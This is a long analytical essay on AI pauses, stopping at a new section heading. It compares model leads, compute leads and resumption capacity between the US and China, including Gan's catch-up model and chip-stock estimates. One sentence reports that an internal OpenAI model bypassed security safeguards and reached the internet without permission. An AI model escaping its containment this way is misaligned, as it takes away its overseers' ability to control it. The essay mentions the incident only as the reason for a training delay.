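# Model lead, compute lead and the capacity to resume after an AI pause

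## What does it mean to be ahead during an AI pause?

An AI pause is a halt to making frontier AI models more capable, whether governments agree on it or a developer imposes it on itself. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and companies in the United States and China build most of them. Advocates of a pause want time to learn how to control these systems and protect them from theft and misuse. The usual worry about a pause is that someone will keep developing AI anyway. Here, a participant is a country or developer that observes the pause, and a holdout is a country that stays out and keeps developing AI. Most writers treat the United States as the participant and China as the holdout, but the same reasoning applies to other pairs.

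Suppose a holdout keeps developing AI for a year while the participants pause, and by the end its best model is as good as theirs. The participants no longer have a better model. But they may have spent the year buying chips and paying their research teams to work out ideas that nobody was allowed to try at scale, so they could still be ahead by other measures, such as the number of data centres.

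### Three kinds of lead

The deployed-model lead is how far one side's best models in use are ahead of the other's. The compute lead is how much more AI computing power ("compute") one side has installed or can soon install. Resumption capacity is how fast a paused side could advance once it restarts, given its chips, teams, data and unused research. Anyone can test two models against each other, and analysts can estimate chip stocks from sales. Resumption capacity is harder to observe because it is a forecast of what would happen after a restart.

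People who argue publicly about a lead in AI often don't specify which of these they mean. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in a policy paper about 2028 that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute", which is a claim about chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned of the danger of a Chinese lead in AI. Bauschard (2026) replied in *The Race to What?*, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?"

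A country that pauses can lose its model lead while keeping its compute lead, as an invented example shows. Country P has 10 million top-end AI chips and a best model that scores 100 on an agreed capability scale. Country H has 2 million chips and a model that scores 76. At full speed, P gains 5 points a month and H gains 2. P pauses and H does not. Twelve months later, H has reached 100 and the deployed-model lead is zero. Over the same period, both countries have increased their chip stocks by half, P to 15 million and H to 3 million. P still has five times as many chips as H, and the absolute gap has grown from 8 million to 12 million.

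What happens next depends on whether P kept its teams together. If it did, and they can go straight back to 5 points a month, then six months after the pause P is at 130 and H is at 112. If the teams scattered and P needs nine months to rebuild them, H reaches 118 before P makes any progress, and P doesn't catch up until fifteen months after the restart. The chip stocks and the scores on the day the pause ends are the same in both cases.

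Real progress is nothing like this smooth. H's speed would probably change too once P stopped producing new models to copy.

### Chips, training and research

Training produces a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Researchers also use chips to test new methods and, increasingly, to run AI models that do part of the research. All of this work shares the same pool of chips, so a developer that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer left for its next model.

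Some proposals would slow AI by regulating how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. A country under such a rule could own five times as many chips as its rival and still use fewer chips than its rival to develop its next model. A compute lead therefore gives a country the potential to build better models, but how much of that potential it uses depends on how its compute is allocated.

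Analysts measure the size of a chip stock by converting different chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

More operations generally give a better model, but so do better methods. Getting more capability from the same amount of compute is called algorithmic progress. It matters for a pause because a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained with the same compute were when they wrote. Some of this progress also needs few chips. The AI Futures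 Project concedes that even if every chip were used to serve customers, human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

A country's compute lead depends on how many chips it adds each year as well as how many it already has. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to an AI Futures Project scenario from 2025, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. At that rate, more than half of the chips running at the end of any year would have been added during that year. Suppose country P's pause also stopped it from buying chips, while H's stock grew 2.25-fold a year. P's five-to-one advantage would fall to about 2.2 to one after a year and vanish after two. P could still have the better model at that point if H's researchers were slow enough.

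### What different pauses freeze

Whether a pause preserves a given lead depends on what exactly it stops, and the proposals differ a good deal.

| Pause | Training | Research on better methods | Chip stock | Use by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Stops above the cap | Continues | Can grow | Continues |
| All compute serves customers | Stops | No experiments on company chips; work on paper continues | Can grow | Continues, with every working chip |
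| Agreement of Scher and colleagues | Stops above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval from 10^22 | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | Inspectors locate and monitor chips and track new ones | Continues for existing AI |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Stops at first, then resumes under a shared ceiling | Continues, in the open | Grows, in audited data centres | Continues |

A cap on training runs is the narrowest of these restrictions. It limits the size of new models but leaves a participant free to buy chips, run experiments below the cap and refine its methods. The participant's lead in deployed models shrinks, while its ability to move quickly later may well increase. Capability that builds up unused in this way is called overhang.

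The rule that companies may use compute only to serve outside customers, and must leave the rest idle, is stricter on research. The AI Futures Project proposes it as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation. Companies would keep their revenue, and so would still have a reason to buy chips. The group expects some evasion. For example, a company might generate training data in advance and store it for later.

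Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much by the figures the proposal cites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a rough but reasonable figure, the sixteen would need around five years to reach the prohibited size. Because better methods could get round a limit on training compute, the agreement would also ban research that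 advances towards superintelligence, and inspectors would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues say one drawback of their agreement is that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they accept this because they think the alternative is worse. They argue that a halt has to cover every country, and they would impose sanctions on states that refuse and, if necessary, disrupt those states' projects.

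The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the text, describes how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the planners think they could find 98.5%. They would move the chips into data centres that each side can audit. Training would resume in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe.

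The planners prefer this to a long standstill because they expect any treaty to break down eventually. They also worry that a cheating government could use the missing 1.5% of chips to develop dangerous AI in secret, although they calculate that this would take more than a decade. Plan A deliberately removes the deployed-model lead by holding both countries to the same ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is part of the plan's appeal to China, which is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, though that is an American guess at Chinese motives.

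Compute, by contrast, keeps growing throughout Plan A. The AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder", because it could fuel a very fast advance if the deal collapsed. The group proposes mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement meant to ensure that the chips are destroyed if that happens.

### Why the question matters now

During 2026, support for slowing down spread through the AI companies. In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to control the pace of automated AI development. They want the option to buy time but do not call for an immediate pause. They say the obstacle is competitive pressure, which discourages both companies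 and countries from slowing down alone. According to a comment published beside the statement, the idea "works only if it is done internationally".

In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The delays that have followed are short. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes two. OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would not begin the main training of its next model until January at the earliest. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's training delay at six weeks or more and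 notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Governments have done less, and the measures the United States and China have agreed on would not slow the development of any model. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports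 that after Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, the Treasury Secretary announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Trump's reluctance reflects the main objection to any American pause, which is that it would help China. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in an article headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts much of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, but he still wants development to slow down. His earlier September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies could take more time over safety without the United States losing its lead, provided that Washington also did not weaken export controls. Those controls protect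 the compute lead but do much less to stop a rival from learning from American models.

The AI Futures Project goes further and defends slowing down even if China does not follow. It puts the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months. Because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods, it expects China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again to stay ahead if Chinese dominance became imminent. The group's one-year estimate concerns the deployed-model lead, but speeding up again would depend on resumption capacity, for which it gives no figure.

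## How long would a holdout need to match the best paused model?

The AI Futures Project bases its one-year estimate on the measurable gap between the best Chinese and American models, and on a judgement about how much China would slow down without new American models to learn from. Measurements of the gap differ by several months. The judgement matters more, because a six-month lead could last anywhere from six months to well over a year after a halt, depending on how much of China's progress comes from its own research.

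### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. To measure how far Chinese models lag American ones on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

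A newer comparison by Epoch AI gives a shorter lag. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, so this lag is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the countries.

A lag measured in months shrinks when the leader speeds up, even if the gap in capability stays the same. China's four-month lag was a gap of eight points on the index, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, eight points take seven months, so if American companies covered them in four, they must have been moving faster than the trend. China's lag could therefore have nearly halved in months without the gap in points getting smaller, and a holdout facing a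 paused rival has to cover the gap in points.

The scores are also rough. Epoch AI's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading Chinese model of December 2025, ran from 141 to 147 points, a spread equal to about five months of progress at the trend rate. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Because companies release models every few weeks or months, a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones, and the lag depends on which of the two an analyst counts from. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and compare the lines.

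The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model from June. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level at hacking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI infers a model's ability from how many tasks it solves and how hard they are, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

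The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on it.

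This is why the percentage gaps in headlines are a poor guide to how far apart models are in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% performance gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, the lowest on record. When two models both score near the maximum on a test, a 3% difference can still represent many months.

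Estimates of the gap varied most for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the gap could narrow to weeks. The blogger thezvi put the gap at at least four months and probably six in *On Kimi K3*, adding that "the months are denser now".

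Kimi K3's results offer support to both sides. People comparing web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of every American rival, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems on a mathematics benchmark where some American models came close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the newest American models at hacking in government tests. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came a close second to Claude Fable 5 on a fully private test of realistic office work, which is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese developers simply train for public tests.

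More recent reports leave the length of the lag uncertain. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 93 days to reach the level of one closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader in July, so the gap has widened if the index still uses the same tests. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

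Together, these estimates support a lag of roughly four to eight months, the same range that the AI Futures Project uses. But they all concern models that outsiders can test. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, for a period that outsiders can't easily check. If an American company did this for three months and a Chinese one for only one month, release dates would understate the American lead by two months.

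The AI Futures Project wants its proposed halt to cover unreleased models, which a rival would have fewer ways to match than released ones. A rival can't train on the answers of a model it has no access to, so it would have to steal the model or do the research itself.

### From lag to catch-up time

A calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of seven months for the American lead when considering what countries would want from an agreement. That figure is a fair description of the lead, but China could need longer than seven months to close it, because the leader covered that stretch at its own speed and the follower may be slower once it has nobody to copy.

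The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how the two are related. Gan splits the follower's progress into its own research, which doesn't depend on the leader, and diffusion, which comes from the leader's published, copied, distilled or stolen work. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower advances by a + δG per month.

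Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. It helps to write u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time is then

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

The calendar lag comes from the period before the halt. Suppose the follower was keeping pace, neither gaining nor losing ground. Then the leader was also moving at a + δG₀, and at that speed it had taken G₀/(a + δG₀) months to cover the gap. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

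T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

When u is close to zero, the ratio is one. A follower that never relied on the leader doesn't slow down when the leader stops, so it closes a six-month gap in six months. The ratio rises with u, because a follower that relied heavily on the leader loses most of its speed as the gap closes.

The AI Futures Project's figures are a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. This gives a ratio of two, for which the formula requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress at the time of the halt.

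If the initial gap is 100 units, both sides gain 16.7 units a month before the halt. The follower gets 13.3 of these from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. In successive three-month periods after the halt, the follower closes 41, 28, 19 and then the last 12 units of the gap. By the end, its monthly gain is a fifth of what it was before the halt.

The AI Futures Project gives the lead as a range, and the answer is sensitive to where the lead falls in that range. The table holds the catch-up time constant at 12 months.

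| Calendar lag | Catch-up time ÷ lag | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Share of the gap diffusion closes each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |

Gan infers these shares, rather than measuring them, from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a one-year catch-up time, which the project offers without a calculation. A different share would give a different catch-up time. With a six-month lag, the formula gives nine months if diffusion supplies 58% of China's progress and 18 months if it supplies 94%.

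Gan also builds a fuller model in which the follower's research speeds up as it adds chips and as better AI helps with the work. In this model the leader halts at the Automated Coder milestone, when AI fully automates software engineering, so the pause is somewhat in the future. Fitted to the same six and 12 months, the model gives a similar result, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's progress at first and closing 10.6% of the gap each month.

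The fuller model provides a check on whether the year is plausible. The fit implies that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer would reach that speed with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

That seems very low for a country with several companies building models close to the frontier. If the follower had 18% of the leader's compute and used it equally well, its own research would run at 42% of the leader's speed. Diffusion would then supply only 41% of its initial progress, and it would catch up in 7.6 months. With half the leader's compute, it would need no diffusion to keep pace and would catch up in six months. The full year is plausible only if Chinese developers have very little compute or get much less out of it than American developers do. The next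 section covers how many chips each side has.

### What still reaches the holdout after a halt

Diffusion covers several different things, and a halt affects them differently.

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" with American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). During talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap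 has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Kimi K3 offers some evidence for both views. thezvi judges it "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in post-training, when a model learns how to answer and act, than in pre-training, the much larger first stage. That would fit with distillation, since a model's answers reveal how it behaves more readily than how its makers built it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weakness at hacking. But Moonshot also does its own research. It developed a new way for a model's layers to draw on the output of earlier layers, which in its experiments gave the same performance with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

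During a halt, developers could keep distilling the paused models for as long as customers could use them. The AI Futures Project's customers-only stopgap would leave plenty of capacity for serving customers, so a Chinese developer could keep buying answers unless the companies found and blocked its accounts. But there would be no new, better models to distill. The follower should learn less from each further batch of a frozen model's answers, which is the main reason to expect diffusion to fade.

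Published methods also remain available, since nobody can withdraw a paper that rivals have already read. Whether new ones appear depends on the terms of the pause. Under the AI Futures Project's quotas, auditors would make sure that companies published any capability advances from their safety research. This removes a company's incentive to disguise capability research as safety work, because its competitors would get the benefit, but a holdout would get it too. The group acknowledges that this openness is less attractive when the United States slows down alone, though it would do little extra harm if Chinese companies were going to steal the methods anyway.

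Open weights matter less when the paused models are American. American companies release some open-weight models, but not their best. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI scores them at about 140 and 150, a gap of more than eight months at the trend rate. A holdout only six months behind would gain little from such a model.

A holdout that stole the best paused model's weights, the numbers set during training, could match the paused side that same day if it had enough chips to run the model, however far behind it had been. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from having security that could withstand a determined state. A pause gives thieves more time to steal the best model before a better one replaces it, but it also gives companies time to protect it. For this reason, the group thinks that slowing down while quickly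 improving security might give the United States a larger lead later on than racing would. Racing doesn't produce much of a lead if China can steal each new model soon after it appears.

### How fast does diffusion fade?

Theft aside, the one-year estimate depends on diffusion weakening steadily as the gap closes. Nobody has observed this, because no leading developer has ever stopped for a year while its rivals carried on. The table shows how long a follower six months behind would take to catch up under other assumptions. The first two rows come from the simple formula with constant speeds, and the last two from Gan's fuller model. The formula and the model both give 12 months for the middle case.

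| What diffusion does after the halt | Months to catch up |
|---|---|
| Stays at full strength until the gap closes | 6 |
| Stays at full strength for half the gap, then fades | 9 |
| Fades in proportion to the gap | 12 |
| Fades in proportion to the gap, but works half as fast | 14.9 |
| Stops on the day of the halt | About 20 |

There are reasons to expect a result nearer the top of the table. A follower may have American papers and model outputs that it hasn't used yet. A model that has stopped changing is also easier to study than one its developer replaces every few months.

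Other evidence suggests that the last part of the gap would be harder to close than the formula implies. Kimi K3 was ahead at building web pages but far behind on the hardest mathematics. If copying transfers some skills much better than others, a follower could match the paused model's average score well before it matched the model at every task, and the catch-up date would depend on which abilities people care about.

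The lower rows show what a participant could gain by protecting its work. Halving the rate of diffusion adds about three months. The gain is limited because by the later stages the follower relies largely on its own research, which keeps speeding up as its stock of chips grows. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do, adds a month and a half. The last row comes from Gan's equation for a follower that does all its own research. No security policy could fully achieve this, because the follower would keep everything it had already learned.

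A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. It can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, because diffusion disappears once the follower catches up. In the example with a gap of 100 units, the leader would need to advance 3.4 units a month, about a fifth of full speed. In Gan's fuller model, it needs to devote only about 0.86% of its compute to making models more capable. If it devotes 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

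The 5% that the AI Futures Project's quotas would leave for capability research is well above the 0.86%, but it might not be enough to keep the lead, because the 0.86%, like the one-year estimate, assumes that the follower's own research is very weak. Suppose again that the follower has 18% of the leader's compute, uses it equally well and puts half of it into research. It would then do as much research as the leader could with 9% of its own compute, and a leader limited to 5% would eventually lose its lead. The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety research would help the leader about as much as another 5%, but the holdout could read that research too.

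## What does a larger chip stock still give once the models are equal?

If the holdout has caught up and both sides run equally good models, the side with more chips can still run more copies of its model at once and do faster research on the next one. The research advantage grows as AI takes over AI research, because the same chips then run both the experiments and the AIs that design them.

### More copies at work

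*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, a May 2025 commentary from the American think tank RAND, argued that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would still be ahead because it had far more chips. It compared AI systems to "virtual employees" who do the work of remote colleagues. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so with ten times China's compute, the United States could put ten times as many to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself.

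The same commentary explains that a country with few chips can still build an excellent model, much as a small factory can make one flagship product but can't make many units or try out many new designs. American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so China can match a single training run by giving it priority. Training several such models at once, or serving as many customers as the American companies do, would be much harder.

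RAND's tenfold figure is somewhat high, since the commentary's own chart shows the United States with 77% of total compute and China with 12%, or about six to one. The number of copies each side can run also depends on how much computing each copy needs. If the holdout's model does the same work with half the computing, a six-to-one lead in chips becomes a three-to-one lead in virtual employees.

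Some chips are also better at running models than at training them. Running a model often depends less on how fast a chip does arithmetic than on how fast it moves data to and from memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an Nvidia H100 but has similar memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI. Per dollar, it may offer as much bandwidth as Nvidia's much newer B300. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they may understate how many copies of a model China can run. However, Nvidia's better software gets more out of its chips in practice. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions, and has no current plans to train models on them.

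More copies don't automatically mean more economic benefit, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* names applications as the area where China is most likely to dominate, since it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. The post describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in compute, and therefore in models, for the ten years or so that China expects to need to catch up in chip production. This is an American blogger's account of Chinese thinking, so it may not match China's actual plans.

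### How many chips does each side have?

Epoch AI based the newest national estimates on customs records, which it could use to trace advanced AI chips because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives national shares since 2022, including the chips that China makes itself. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reports further figures from the same research. The table also includes RAND's older estimate.

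| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, total capacity | May 2025 | 77% | 12% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power newly acquired | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given |
| Number of AI chips | October 2026 | Not given | About 18% |

China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Its lead seems to be growing, since its share of new computing power in early 2026 was higher than its share since 2022.

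Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's stock. That puts China's total at around two million, or a tenth of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. But the estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the other figures are right, the American lead was about nine to one at the low end of that range and five to one at the high end.

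Nanos, Patel and Sherman say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If those chips deliver as much computing per watt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025, they amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the count may include chips that arrived in 2026.

National totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five American developers at the end of 2025: OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI alone was using nearly as much compute as all of China had.

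Yet the five together were using only 6.1 million, less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest run things like recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The American stock would therefore give a paused developer an advantage only if the chips' owners rented them to it or the government made them do so.

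A holdout could offset part of its disadvantage by concentrating its chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. It argued that China could catch up or even take the lead if it pooled its chips better than the United States did. A single Chinese project with half of China's stock at the end of 2025 would have had about a million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.7 million but was using about half of them for research and training, so the Chinese project could have had slightly more research compute.

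However, chips that are counted together can be hard to connect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre. Many experiments can run at separate sites, but a large training run is harder to split between them.

The customs figures also leave out foreign chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, because those chips are never imported into China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot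 expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

Rented chips matter especially during a pause because a developer can add them quickly. Epoch AI's work on lead times, discussed below, puts the wait for a modest number of rented chips close to zero. A holdout that can still rent abroad could grow its usable compute within weeks. It could lose that compute just as quickly, whereas the United States could not so easily switch off chips inside China.

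### How much faster is research with ten times the chips?

People still direct most AI research, so a country with fewer chips can partly compensate with more or better researchers. That will become harder as models take over the work. One sign of this change is that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When models do the research, a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

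Estimates of the speedup from a tenfold compute advantage range from 2.5 to five times. In the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, ten times the compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold, a figure the modellers chose partly on the basis of interviews and surveys. Under Gan's square-root assumption, ten times the chips give 3.2 times the speed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress feeds on itself.

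All three can be written in the same form:

speed ratio = (chip ratio)^ε

The exponent ε is about 0.4 for the AI Futures Model, 0.5 for Gan and 0.7 for the intelligence explosion. These exponents let us estimate the effect of other leads, including the current one of about seven to one.

| Chips in use for research, leader against follower | Experiments only, ε = 0.4 | Gan, ε = 0.5 | Intelligence explosion, ε = 0.7 |
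|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.3 times the speed | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 to 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Each column measures something different. The first measures research effort at a given moment, when only the chips for experiments increase and the researchers stay the same. The second, Gan's, measures how fast capability rises for a model that is already good enough to automate programming, and Gan assumes the square root rather than measuring it. The third measures how long a whole explosion lasts. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about ten weeks with ten times the chips.

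Much of the difference between 2.5 and five probably comes from using AIs as researchers. In the AI Futures Model, a hundred times as much coding labour raises research effort two- to threefold, so ten times as much should raise it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. If models do the coding, ten times the chips provide ten times the labour as well as ten times the experiments. Multiplying the 2.5 from experiments by the gain from labour gives 3.5 to 4.3. Extra chips could also run larger and more capable models as researchers, which might account for the rest of the difference.

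In the AI Futures Model, adding coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because the coders end up waiting for experiments to finish. A follower with excellent AI programmers but few chips would reach that limit sooner than a leader with the same programmers and many chips.

The chip shares also provide a test of the one-year catch-up estimate, which fits Gan's model only if China's own research runs at 13% of American speed. China has 10% of AI compute and the United States has 72%, so China has about 14% as much. If both countries used their chips equally well and put the same share of them into research, Chinese research would run at about 37% of American speed. Interpolating between the cases Gan reports then gives a catch-up time of about eight months.

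Comparing companies doesn't support the one-year estimate either. DeepSeek's 1% of world compute was between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's share. Weaker software and the new limits on renting could slow China by more than the chip counts suggest, but they would have to cut its research speed by about two-thirds for it to fall to 13%. If China had as much compute as the United States and was still six months behind, it would catch up in only 4.4 months under Gan's model.

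### How the chip lead changes during a pause

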